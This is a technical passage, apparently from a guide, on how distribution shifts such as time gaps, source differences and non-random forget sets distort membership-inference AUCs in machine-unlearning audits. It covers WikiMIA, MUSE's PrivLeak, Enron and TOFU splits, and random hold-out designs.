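If the sets do differ, one possible solution is to require an attack to exceed the blind baseline's AUC instead of 0.5. Das and colleagues suggest rigorously filtering the data, then comparing attacks with strong blind baselines. Emelyanov and colleagues say that when a dataset is biased, the baseline should be a lower bound for proposed attacks.

Meeus and colleagues find that comparing an attack with a baseline that doesn't use the model is insufficient, for two reasons. When the baseline is almost perfect, no attack can do much better, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model remembers nothing. Any baseline also gives only a lower bound on how distinguishable the sets are, so an attack may beat it by exploiting a subtler difference that the baseline missed.

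The DALL-E images illustrate the second point. Against one model, Cambrian-1, the best attack in Zhu and colleagues' comparison scored 0.949. That is above the blind AUCs of 0.729 and 0.874 but below the 0.999, so an auditor's conclusion about the same model and images depends on whose baseline they use. The conclusion for GigaSpeech could also change with a different baseline. The attacks on the two audio models scored 0.876 and 0.905, above the best blind score of 0.789, but Dong and colleagues did not report a baseline that combined all three groups of attributes.

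The rule can also fail when the baseline is complete. Suppose 400 of the publisher's 500 forget-set articles are market reports and 100 are features, while the hold-out set has 100 reports and 400 features. Within each type, scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and reports score one point higher than features for reasons unrelated to training. The AUCs are then:

| | Article type alone | Model score, all articles | Model score, within each type | Type and model score combined |
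|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual memory | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Residual memory of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the model remembers every article in the forget set, but its score of 0.77 is below the baseline of 0.80, so an auditor following the rule would pass the model.

### What the model's score adds

The two right-hand columns of the table show whether the model's score helps predict membership once the records' attributes are known, which is a better question. One way to test this is to divide the records into *strata*, groups with the same attributes, and compare forget and hold-out records only within each group. Reports are then compared with reports and features with features, so the difference between types cancels. The AUC is 0.50 without memory and 0.64 with it.

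Strata become impractical when there are many attributes, since most groups will contain few records. The alternative is to train two classifiers on the same folds, one with the attributes alone and one with the attributes plus the model's score. In a logistic regression, the larger classifier has the form

log-odds of belonging to the forget set = α + β × attributes + γ × model score

If the score adds no information beyond the attributes, γ is zero. In the table's example, γ is 0 without residual memory and 0.5 with it. A negative γ would point to over-forgetting. The auditor should also run the comparison on the original model, as with any removal audit.

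*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) uses this design with artificial non-members, generated by a model trained on some of the members. One classifier uses each record and the target model's loss on it, and the baseline uses the record without that loss. The difference in their performance estimates leakage. A weak baseline would make that estimate too high, so the baseline also uses the loss of a helper model trained on synthetic data. The helper's loss measures how predictable a record is without any memory of the members.

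Kazmi and colleagues expressed leakage as ε, a measure from differential privacy of how much one record can affect what a model reveals. For an image classifier trained for 100 passes over its data, their estimate was 1.16, close to the 1.22 they obtained with real non-members from the same distribution. For a GPT-2 language model trained for 37 passes, the estimate was 0.22, compared with 1.04 using real non-members. The baseline could separate real from generated text even more easily than real from generated images, so the model's loss had less room to improve on it. They acknowledge that their figure is not a lower bound on leakage, because it depends on the baseline separating real from generated data as well as possible.

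The same dependence affects strata and logistic regression. If paywalled reports are harder to predict than free ones and the auditor has not recorded paywall status, the model's loss can act as a proxy for that status and make γ positive even if the model has memorized nothing. Both methods also need overlap between the sets. If every forget-set article were a report and every hold-out article a feature, no stratum would contain both, and a regression could separate the types only by extrapolating. LibriSpeech comes close to this because its metadata alone separate the two splits perfectly. Adjusting for those attributes cannot recover a membership signal, so the auditor needs a different hold-out set.

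## Check for a gap in time

In published studies of language models, the two comparison sets often differ in age. A *temporal shift* is a distribution shift that arises because people wrote or collected the two sets at different times. It entered the field in 2023, when researchers began taking members from before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, and non-members from after it. Meeus and colleagues trace the practice to two papers, one by Shi and colleagues and an earlier one of their own.

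A removal audit can end up with the same design by accident. If a developer copied the publisher's whole archive through 2022, the only articles certain to be outside the training data are those from 2023 onwards.

### WikiMIA

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. For non-members, they collected event pages created after 1 January 2023 and discarded those with little prose, such as timelines and lists, which left 394. For members, they drew 394 event pages at random from before 2017, because models such as LLaMA and OPT came out later and trained on Wikipedia. They automated the collection so that others could update the non-members for newer models. Their test, Min-K% Prob, averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the best older test.

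Das and colleagues tested date detection, which labels a text as a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. This rule alone identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best reported attack and 94.7% for their bag-of-words classifier.

Meeus and colleagues found that the words their classifier relied on most were mainly years, including 2014, 2022 and 2023. A page about an event almost always gives its date. Shortening the texts hardly helps, because the classifier's AUC was still 0.988 on 32-token excerpts.

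Shi and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts, to see whether the tests could recognise reworded training data. Min-K% Prob did almost as well, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.74 on one LLaMA model. This could mean that the model remembers content as well as wording, but it could also mean that the test responds to the period of a text, since a paraphrase normally keeps the event and its date.

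### Changing only the date of the non-members

Duan and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem. They studied the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection with an official test set. For *Temporal Wikipedia*, they took members from the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which predates March 2020, and non-members from articles created between August 2023 and January 2024. They formatted the new articles like the Pile's and cut all texts to at most 200 words.

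*Temporal arXiv* uses papers from arXiv, an online archive of research. The members date from before July 2020. Duan and colleagues compared them with seven sets of non-members, ranging from August 2020 to June 2023. The AUC generally rose as the gap widened. The model and the source of the members stayed the same, so stronger memory cannot explain the increase.

They attribute this to newer texts sharing fewer phrases with the training data. They measured the share of each non-member's seven-word sequences that also occur in the Pile. The average was 13.9% for the later Wikipedia articles. For articles from the Pile's own test set, the paper gives an average of 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another.

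Their filter, which keeps only non-members with at most 20% overlap, raised the AUC on biomedical papers. It can be used to check this explanation because it leaves the period unchanged. The table gives AUCs on Wikipedia for the largest model.

| Test | Ordinary non-members | Same period, low overlap | Later articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
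| Loss divided by compressed file size | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Loss compared with slightly altered copies | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Loss minus a second model's loss | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Low overlap alone produces nearly the whole increase for the plain loss test, but less than half of it for the test that uses a second model. One possible reason is that the second model dates from 2023, while the Pile's text ends in 2020, so the second model may predict text on newer topics better than Pythia does. An auditor who uses a second model to correct for difficulty should therefore also check its training cutoff.

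Low overlap also explains why the problem would persist after a perfect removal. A model retrained without the publisher's 500 articles would still have trained on thousands of other texts from the same years, with the same names and phrases, so it would predict the 500 articles better than later ones.

The formula d = m + b gives a rough estimate of the error. For Min-K% Prob, the AUC rises from 0.517 with ordinary non-members to 0.719 with later ones, which corresponds to an increase in d from 0.06 to 0.82. If the ordinary comparison has no shift, b is about 0.76 for the later one. After complete removal, m would be zero and the AUC would still be about 0.70.

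In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly this case. They replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set and kept the pages from after 2023 as non-members. The Pythia models had trained on neither set, so this was a negative control. Min-K% Prob still separated the two with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as on WikiMIA itself.

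The AUC was close to 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the Pile's own training and validation sets, and near 0.4 on the Pile's arXiv papers and web pages. It ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets, so the result from a single unlucky subset could look as convincing as the one on WikiMIA. Maini and colleagues recommend repeating any such test over several random splits.

### Thresholds that test for age

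A gap in time also makes a test's calibration unreliable. An auditor who sets the threshold on newer articles would underestimate how often the test wrongly flags older ones that the model never saw. Duan and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the later Wikipedia articles, then applied them to non-members from the Pile's own period. Min-K% Prob wrongly flagged 10.3% of these and the loss test 9.8%. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the later articles, both tests wrongly flagged about 24% of the older non-members.

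A gap in time may have affected one of the best-known applications of Min-K% Prob. Shi and colleagues set a threshold using BookMIA, their set of excerpts from memorised and newer books, then applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in Books3, a collection within the Pile, to test whether GPT-3 had trained on them. For nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have trained on many of these books, but the threshold came from comparing older books with newer ones, so older books outside its training data might also have exceeded the threshold. Testing a sample of such books would have shown how often that happens.

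Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact data behind the earlier studies, so they said it was inconclusive whether the time gap alone explained those studies' high scores.

### Papers dated by their citations

Starting the non-members immediately after the cutoff does not close the gap if the members go back many years. In their earlier paper, Meeus and co-authors took non-members from arXiv papers of March 2023, just after the training cutoff of the OpenLLaMA model. The members were all the arXiv papers in its training data, whatever their age. Their best attack identified 5.9% of members at an FPR of 1%.

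Das and colleagues rebuilt this all-years set and looked only at citations. The texts included the papers' source code, where citation labels often contain a year. They extracted those years and guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. The rule caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. It misses the others because most papers cite recent work, but a paper that cites nothing recent is very unlikely to be new.

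Temporal arXiv has the same weakness. With non-members from August 2020, the first month in the series, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.753, slightly above the 0.745 of the best attack that used a model. Also sampling the members from just before the cutoff removes much of the difference between members and non-members.

### How the datasets spread

By September 2024, Meeus and colleagues had identified at least ten new attacks evaluated on sets collected after the fact. Min-K%++, ReCaLL, PAC, SURP, SaMIA and CON-ReCall all relied at least partly on WikiMIA. Some developers also tested their attacks on random splits of the Pile. When Meeus and colleagues re-ran five newer attacks on such splits, all five performed close to chance. The ranking of these attacks on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence of which one an auditor should use.

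Other researchers built new sets on the same principle. Meeus and colleagues applied their classifier to several of them:

| Dataset | Texts before and after the cutoff | Blind AUC | Some predictive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | Wikipedia event pages | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| arXiv, all years | Full research papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| StackMIA | Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.61 | magnetic, people, surface |
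| ArXivMIA | Abstracts of research papers | 0.60 | training, github |

Abstracts rarely contain dates, so the texts in ArXivMIA mostly lack the most obvious clue to when they were written. The words that still predict membership reflect a change in what researchers write about. Deleting every mention of a year from a set of texts would therefore reduce a temporal shift but not eliminate it.

The problem also affected studies of privacy protection. Meeus and colleagues name two that relied on such sets. In one, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used WikiMIA to study whether watermarking, which subtly alters a model's choice of words, makes membership harder to detect. The other study, *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024), is a removal audit.

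The developers of Yi-6B gave Yao and colleagues a sample of the model's training data, which most outside researchers don't have. They drew their forget sets from this sample and compared them with newer material of the same kind, which for books was the newer half of BookMIA. They tested seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable. They measured the result with the AUC of Min-K% Prob and took a score closer to 0.5 as a sign of better unlearning. The table also reports perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

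| Forget set | Comparison set | Original model's perplexity, forget and comparison | AUC before | AUC after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arXiv papers | Papers from August 2023 | 3.65 and 3.69 | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| 2,000 GitHub code files | Files from November 2023 | 2.40 and 3.42 | 0.819 | 0.743 |
| 100 books | 50 newer books | 7.62 and 10.11 | 0.740 | 0.585 |

The test was barely above chance on the arXiv papers before unlearning began, so a fall of half a percentage point is not evidence of successful removal. The test did find a difference for the books and code, but part of that difference may have come from the age of the material. Yao and colleagues attributed the higher perplexity on the newer material to weaker generalisation. New books and code could also be harder to predict because their subjects, libraries and style had changed.

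The distinction matters because they also used the newer material to set a target for unlearning. Retraining Yi-6B was too expensive, so they used the original model's perplexity on the newer material to estimate a retrained model's perplexity on the forget set. They then tuned each unlearning method towards that estimate. If newer books are intrinsically harder to predict, the target for books is too high, and a method that reaches it has forgotten too much.

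On code, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set to 3.53, slightly past the target of 3.42, yet the AUC stayed at 0.743. This could be due to residual memory or to a difference between old and new code in the rare tokens that Min-K% Prob measures. Testing unseen files from the same period as the forget set would have helped distinguish them.

### Use and correction since 2025

The practice continued after this criticism. WikiMIA-24, a 2025 dataset, widened the gap by keeping the members from before 2017 and moving the non-members to after 2024. In December 2025, Emelyanov and colleagues checked recent text and image benchmarks, including one from the same paper as WikiMIA-24. They reported severe distribution shifts in most.

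*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) isolates the effect in artificial data, where the size of the shift is known. It applies the loss test to a simple regression model, first with 2,000 non-members from the training distribution and then with 2,000 from a distribution with a different mean. If the evaluation doesn't adjust for the shift, the attack looks stronger than it is.

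In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a replacement. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and selected members to match the non-members in word frequencies and, where records had dates, in time. A bag-of-words classifier then averaged an AUC of 0.50.

With this correction, the best of the 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged an AUC of 0.68. It scored 0.59 on text from the main phase of training and 0.78 on data from a later phase, which included curated mathematics problems. Some membership signal therefore remains without a time gap, and its strength depends heavily on the kind of data. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sets, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, far more than the best test's 0.18 margin over chance.

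### When age is the question

Duan and colleagues point out that telling members from later non-members is a realistic task with practical uses, though it differs from the standard membership test. A regulator might want to know whether a developer's training data extend past the date a licence expired. For that question, the model's familiarity with a period's topics and vocabulary is useful evidence, so an auditor has no reason to remove it.

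Comparing articles from different periods cannot show whether the model still remembers 500 particular articles, because the retain set may include other publishers' coverage of the same events. An auditor can report that the model is familiar with news from 2021, as long as the report doesn't present this as a failure to remove one publisher's coverage.

### Checks before an audit

The check starts with a table of dates that lists when the author wrote each record, when the publisher posted it, when anyone last edited it and when the developer or auditor collected it. The next step is to count the records in each set by month. If the two sets have no months in common, reweighting can't correct for the gap, and the hold-out set needs older unseen records.

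An auditor can extract the latest date mentioned in the text of each record and compare the two sets. Suppose 200 of the publisher's 500 hold-out articles mention 2024 or later and none of the forget-set articles do. A rule that flags every article without such a date flags the whole forget set at an FPR of 60%, which gives an AUC of 0.70. Web addresses should be checked the same way, because news sites often include the year and month in them.

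For research papers, court rulings and other documents with references, an audit can record the most recent year each document cites. It is useful to check the extremes of these years as well as the average. The all-years arXiv set was easiest to separate at its old end, where a simple rule could identify members with no errors.

One way to check for a gap in time is to list the words and short phrases that are far more common in one set than in the other, then look up when they came into use. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from the previous month to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and "iccvfinalcopy" marks submissions to a computer-vision conference with a March deadline. A developer with access to the training data can also use the overlap check that Duan and colleagues recommend. It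 measures the share of seven-word sequences in the hold-out set that also appear in the training data, and compares it with the same share for a random sample left out of training. A clearly lower share in the hold-out set is a warning.

The publisher's auditor should compare the opening and closing lines of the records, where websites put their standard text, for changes in templates. Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, changed the ending of some of its links from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues used such details in the first 1,000 characters of each file to identify 55.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The auditor should strip bylines, copyright notices and subscription messages from both sets with the same script, then rerun the blind baseline.

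The date a text was crawled and the date it was written can differ by more than a century. The Gutenberg members and non-members were all books first published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers added the non-members to the site later. Even with the formatting removed, Das and colleagues could still identify 16.6% of members. In Temporal Wikipedia, by contrast, an article created in 2023 may describe a much older event. For pages that change, the auditor should use the version the developer collected, since today's version may contain later edits.

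Data collected at different times can also come from different sources. Miyamoto and colleagues treat time and source as separate causes of bias in image data, and an auditor should record them separately for text too. For example, Yao and colleagues' newer code files came only from repositories with permissive licences. If the forget set included other kinds of repository, matching the dates alone would not remove that difference.

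## Check how the forget set and hold-out set were chosen

The forget set and the hold-out set can differ even when they come from the same website and the same months, because removal requests don't pick records at random. A request covers one person, one author, one topic or, in an image model, one class. The request fixes the forget set, so an auditor can choose only the hold-out set, whereas a researcher studying membership inference can choose both the members and the non-members.

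Sometimes no comparable text is left for the hold-out set. For example, a novelist may ask a developer to remove all her books when the developer trained on every one of them. The auditor then has to use another novelist's work, which may be easier or harder for the model to predict, or wait for her next book, which brings back the gap in time.

The result of an audit can also depend on whose data the developer removes. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested the removal of phone numbers from GPT-2 models trained on Enron emails. Some forget sets were random and others came from minority groups. For a method that retrains the model on random labels, the leakage score from Min-K% Prob was 0.168 for the random set and 0.355 for the minority set at the highest of three complexity settings. At the lowest setting, the random set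 scored higher, at 0.166 compared with 0.136 for the minority set. A higher score for the minority set could mean that the model remembers more of that data, or that the hold-out set resembles the random records more closely than the minority records.

A benchmark with a random forget set therefore makes a fair comparison easier, but it says less about the requests that developers actually receive.

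### PrivLeak

MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has one corpus with a random split and one without. Its privacy measure is still in use. In October 2026, *Nullify* (2026) called it the most discriminative metric on the benchmark's news articles. The measure is called *PrivLeak*:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Both AUCs come from running Min-K% Prob on the same forget and hold-out sets. Lee and colleagues report the result as a percentage, where zero means the unlearned model scores the same as the retrained one. A large negative value indicates under-unlearning, and a large positive value indicates over-unlearning. They accept values from −5% to 5%.

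The signs look reversed, since a model that still remembers the forget set would normally have the higher AUC. Lee and colleagues' released code treats the forget set as non-members and the hold-out set as members, according to its instructions, so an AUC near 0 means the model remembers the forget set almost perfectly. Subtracting a MUSE AUC from 1 gives the conventional AUC, in which higher means more memory.

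The direction affects the size of PrivLeak as well as its sign. On the news articles, the original model's PrivLeak is −99.8, but it would be close to +90 if calculated from conventional AUCs. PrivLeak values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same direction.

The MUSE paper notes in a footnote that the retrained model's AUC is generally about 0.5, "though sometimes there are intrinsic distribution shifts" that "may bias the baseline away from 0.5". Dividing by the retrained model's score allows for such a shift only to the extent that it affects the unlearned and retrained models alike.

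### News: a random split

For the News corpus, Lee and colleagues collected BBC articles from after August 2023 and split them at random into forget, retain and hold-out sets. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which came out before the articles, so the base model had seen none of them. *Unilogit* (2025) reports 3,554 passages in the forget set and 3,555 in the retain set, and applies unlearning to 889 items from the forget set.

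The retrained model's AUC on News is 0.47, or 0.53 in the conventional direction. Because the split was random, the difference from 0.5 is most likely due to chance. Chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.04 with 100 records in each set, and by about 0.014 with 900. Lee and colleagues give confidence intervals for their other scores but not for PrivLeak, so a reader can't tell how precise the 0.47 is.

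That imprecision matters because the tolerance is narrow. Five per cent of 0.47 is 0.024, so a model passes only if its MUSE AUC lies between roughly 0.45 and 0.49. A model with an AUC of exactly 0.50 would have a PrivLeak of 6.4 and fail for over-unlearning. The method in *Nullify* scores −5.18, which is far closer to zero than the methods it is compared with but still just outside the tolerance.

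A useless model can come just as close. After gradient ascent on News, the model had a PrivLeak of 5.2, but it could not reproduce the forget articles or answer any questions about the forget or retain articles. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) warns that such metrics are hard to interpret when a model collapses for reasons unrelated to memorisation. A collapsed model may predict the forget and hold-out sets equally badly, which puts its AUC near 0.5 without making it resemble a retrained model.

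In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to PrivLeak on other grounds. Their method, which blocks forbidden words as the model generates text and leaves its parameters unchanged, had a PrivLeak of 109.6 on News. They say of this score that differences between data splits, temporal shifts and distributional gaps can make the measure unreliable and inflate false positives. They add that earlier work advises caution because News is time-dependent.

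The random split removes most of the concern about time. All the articles are newer than Llama 2, but the forget and hold-out sets cover the same period. A shift between the sets also can't plausibly explain a score of 109.6, which corresponds to a MUSE AUC of about 0.985 on a benchmark where the retrained model scores 0.47. The blocking itself evidently makes the forget articles stand out.

The concern about variability has more support. Using figures from an earlier study, Deng and colleagues list PrivLeak scores on News of 17.0 for gradient ascent and 15.0 for negative preference optimization, a method that treats the forget set as examples of unwanted output. Lee and colleagues reported 5.2 and 24.4, which reverses the order of the two methods. Both methods had destroyed the model's other abilities in both studies, and PrivLeak may be especially unstable for such models.

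### Books: an unexplained score

In the Books corpus, the forget set is 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is articles about the series from a fan wiki. According to the paper's appendix, the hold-out set is another 0.6 million tokens of Harry Potter books, so it matches the forget set in author and genre, unlike the wiki articles.

Lee and colleagues don't explain in the appendix how they divided the series. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes the forget set as four books, which suggests that they assigned whole volumes to each set. Volumes differ more than random passages do, if only because their characters differ.

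The verbatim score in the table measures how closely a model reproduces the rest of a passage after seeing its opening. The knowledge scores measure how well the model answers questions that GPT-4 wrote about the text.

| Corpus and model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
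| News, gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25.0 |

After gradient ascent on Books, the model no longer reproduces text or answers questions, yet Lee and colleagues classify its PrivLeak of −25.0 as "under-unlearn". That classification could be correct, because a model that writes nonsense can still assign slightly higher probabilities to text it trained on than to other text, and Min-K% Prob would detect this.

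A distribution shift could produce the same value. If the hold-out volumes are easier to predict than the forget volumes, a retrained model would have a MUSE AUC above 0.5. A collapsed model that predicts both sets equally badly would have an AUC near 0.5, below the retrained model's, so its PrivLeak would be negative even if it remembered nothing.

The retrained model's AUC would help to decide between these explanations. Lee and colleagues report it only for News, but their other results limit how high it can be on Books. One method, which combines the original model's predictions with those of a copy trained further on the books, has a PrivLeak of 56.5 on Books, so its AUC is 1.565 times the retrained model's. Because no AUC can exceed 1, the retrained model's MUSE AUC on Books is at most 1/1.565, or 0.64. The same calculation on News gives a limit of 0.477, just above the reported 0.47.

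In the conventional direction, the retrained AUC on Books must therefore be at least 0.36. For any assumed value, the published PrivLeak scores determine the AUCs of the other two models:

| Retrained model (assumed) | Original model | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

If the retrained AUC is 0.36, the forget volumes are harder to predict than the hold-out set and gradient ascent leaves the model close to chance, so shift could explain most of the −25.0. If it is 0.50, the sets match on average and the 0.63 looks like a real membership signal. The published figures are compatible with both cases, so the −25.0 doesn't establish that gradient ascent left memory behind, but it can't be dismissed as an artefact either.

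The original model's score is also odd. It reproduces the books almost word for word, but if the retrained model's AUC is anywhere near 0.5, the original's conventional AUC is only about 0.8. On News, where the original model had memorised much less text, its AUC is above 0.99. Forget volumes that are harder to predict would lower the Books AUC. Ordinary generalisation would also lower it, because a model trained on some of the novels will predict the others better too.

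A blind baseline, which Lee and colleagues don't report, would be of limited help here. It could probably separate whole volumes by the names of their characters, but that wouldn't show how much the names affect Min-K% Prob. Running the test on ICLM-7B, the base model for Books, would be more informative. Lee and colleagues say that its pretraining data did not contain the novels, so any gap it shows between the two sets must have a cause other than fine-tuning on the forget set. Publishing the retrained model's AUC would also help.

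*DUSK* (2025), another unlearning benchmark, tests whether a method can remove some documents while preserving facts that also appear in others. Its forget set may therefore share knowledge with the retain set, while its hold-out set is entirely unseen. Because of this mismatch, the forget documents may resemble even a retrained model's training data more than the hold-out documents do. *DUSK* also measures leakage relative to a retrained model.

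### Enron emails: a test that found no memory

An audit of personal data can fail even before unlearning, if the test does not detect memory in the original model. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can unlearn personal details from the public Enron emails. On the forget set, the Min-K% Prob test had an AUC of 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards. The AUC started below chance (0.5) and barely changed, so the test could not show whether the model had forgotten anything.

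Chen and colleagues attribute this to what Min-K% Prob measures. It estimates whether a whole text was in the training data, whereas they want to know whether a model will reveal a particular phone number or email address. They therefore excluded Min-K% Prob from their benchmark and instead questioned the model directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and then after further fine-tuning.

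Their explanation is plausible, but the AUCs alone do not rule out a distribution shift. An AUC of 0.436 corresponds to a gap of about −0.23 standard deviations. If the original model had any memory of the forget set, a shift in the opposite direction must have outweighed its effect, unless the result is due to chance. The archive is public, so a comparison set drawn from it could also contain emails that the base model saw in pretraining. If the AUC is computed in the same direction as in MUSE, the conventional figures are 0.564 and 0.576, which would mean a weak membership signal that unlearning did not reduce.

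Prompting the model directly for personal details makes the audit less dependent on a hold-out set, because a model is unlikely to output a correct phone number by chance. But the outputs of a model that passes this test may still reveal that a person's emails were in its training data.

Chen and colleagues also examined how unlearning some people's details affects other people's. The effect correlated strongly with how similarly two records would change the model's parameters in training (0.73), but not with who had emailed whom (−0.04). An auditor who takes hold-out emails from a person's regular correspondents therefore can't assume that unlearning affects those emails the way it affects the forget set.

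### Deleting a whole class of images

In image classification, a removal request may cover a whole class, such as every picture of an automobile. The usual check is whether the model stops recognising that class. A model retrained without those pictures can't label anything "automobile" because it never learned the label, so zero accuracy on the class looks like complete removal.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, finds that this check misses a difference between retrained and unlearned models. Retrained models tend to assign images from the deleted class to similar classes, so a model that has never seen an automobile may call it a truck. Suppose a retrained model assigns "truck" an average probability of 0.7 on automobile pictures, while an unlearned model spreads its predictions evenly over the nine remaining classes and assigns it 0.11.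 Both models have zero accuracy on automobiles, but an observer can easily tell them apart by their predictions.

The paper uses this difference in an attack that examines a model's predictions on related classes, and finds that many leading unlearning methods are vulnerable to it. It also proposes an unlearning method that moves probability towards similar classes, as retraining does.

The same behaviour makes it risky to compare a deleted class with a different class. Suppose an auditor compares automobiles with frogs, and the retrained model was trained on neither. It may be confident about automobiles because its training data includes trucks, and less confident about frogs because nothing in that data resembles them. A test based on confidence would separate the two classes, and the auditor could mistake this for memory of automobiles. To test whether the whole class is gone, the auditor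 can instead compare the unlearned model's predictions on automobiles with those of retrained models.

A correction designed for one kind of shift may not help with another. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) distinguishes between covariate shift, where both sets have the same classes but different inputs, and class-support shift, where the comparison data lack entire classes. Its correction is for covariate shift.

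### Questions to ask about a benchmark's splits

- Did the benchmark's creators select individual records, or whole people, books and classes? TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, has a 1% forget set. That is 40 pairs but only two authors, so anything unusual about one author affects half the set.
- Did the same procedure produce both sets? *OpenUnlearning* (2025) added PrivLeak to TOFU and needed new hold-out data, which its authors made by repeating the original generation procedure. This is a sensible approach, but a later batch can still differ from the first, so it needs a blind baseline too.
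- Is the hold-out set separate from the retain set? *EvoMU* (2026) stresses that it must be for PrivLeak. Retain records are members, so a forget set that looks just like them is a sign of failed removal.
- Could the base model have seen the hold-out records before fine-tuning? Lee and colleagues chose their base models to avoid this, but with a public archive such as the Enron emails an auditor has to check.
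- What are the AUCs of the original and retrained models, in which direction do they run, and how many records do they come from? PrivLeak alone gives none of this information.
- Does the retain set cover the subjects of both sets equally well?
- Does the forget set resemble a real request? A good result on randomly chosen BBC articles is weak evidence that the same method could remove everything by one reporter.

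## Randomise before training

Checks on words, dates and sources find only the differences an auditor thinks to look for. A developer can avoid this problem by flipping a coin for each record before training and using only the records assigned heads. Membership is then independent of every attribute, measured or not, as in the random image splits described earlier. The shift b in the formula d = m + b is zero on average, and the auditor can calculate how far from zero it usually falls by chance.

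Random assignment has to happen before training, so this design cannot help audit a model that has already been trained. To use it, a developer can hold back a random part of its ordinary data. A developer or a publisher can also plant artificial records and hold back others made in the same way.

### Reserve part of the data

Suppose the developer keeps a random tenth of the publisher's archive out of training. The publisher later lists 550 articles for removal without knowing which ones were kept out. About 495 of them will have been in the training data and form the forget set. The other 55 or so form the hold-out set. The publisher's reasons for choosing these articles apply equally to both sets, so the comparison is fair even though the request is far from random.

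The comparison between trained and reserved articles is no longer fair if the publisher builds its list by testing which articles the model can recite. Any reserved articles on that list would be there only because they are unusually easy to predict. The developer must also either train on all versions of an article or reserve them all, since training on one version teaches the model much of what is in the others.

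Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show that a hold-out set from a different source can make an audit misleading. They fine-tuned small language models on excerpts from BookMIA's older books, then retrained them without the forget set. When they compared the forget set with the benchmark's non-members, which come from newer books, the AUC for one retrained model was 0.257. When they replaced the non-members with 300 excerpts that came from the same pool as the forget set and had not been used in fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.523. They ran this check on only one model, and only after seeing the first result. But with 200 forget-set records and 300 others, chance typically moves an AUC less than 0.03 from 0.5, so it cannot explain the 0.257.

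Some developers already have an unplanned random split. If they shuffled the data before training and saved a checkpoint partway through, that checkpoint has trained on the earlier records (members) but not the later ones (non-members). *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of split with Pythia checkpoints saved near the end of the first pass through the data. Its blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance. Developers cannot use this split to audit the final model, which has trained on both groups, but they could rehearse an unlearning procedure on the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues advise developers to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

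### Near-chance results on the Pile

Most published attacks do little better than chance on random splits. The Pile's official training and test records were split randomly, and the bag-of-words AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55 reported earlier come from seven of its subsets. Meeus and colleagues also ran 11 attacks on Pythia-6.9B, using 500 members and 500 non-members from a lightly deduplicated version of six of those subsets, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on five smaller Pythia models, and every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513.

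With 500 records in each set, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.018. Only three of the 66 results on Pythia-6.9B differ from 0.5 by more than twice that, which is about as many as chance would produce. But one attack, which compares Pythia's loss on a text with that of another model, LLaMA-2, scored above 0.5 on all six subsets, with an average of 0.524. Chance would usually move an average of six such results by less than 0.01, so this attack probably detects a weak signal.

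Do the models remember little, then, or are the attacks too weak to detect what they remember?

### What stronger attacks find

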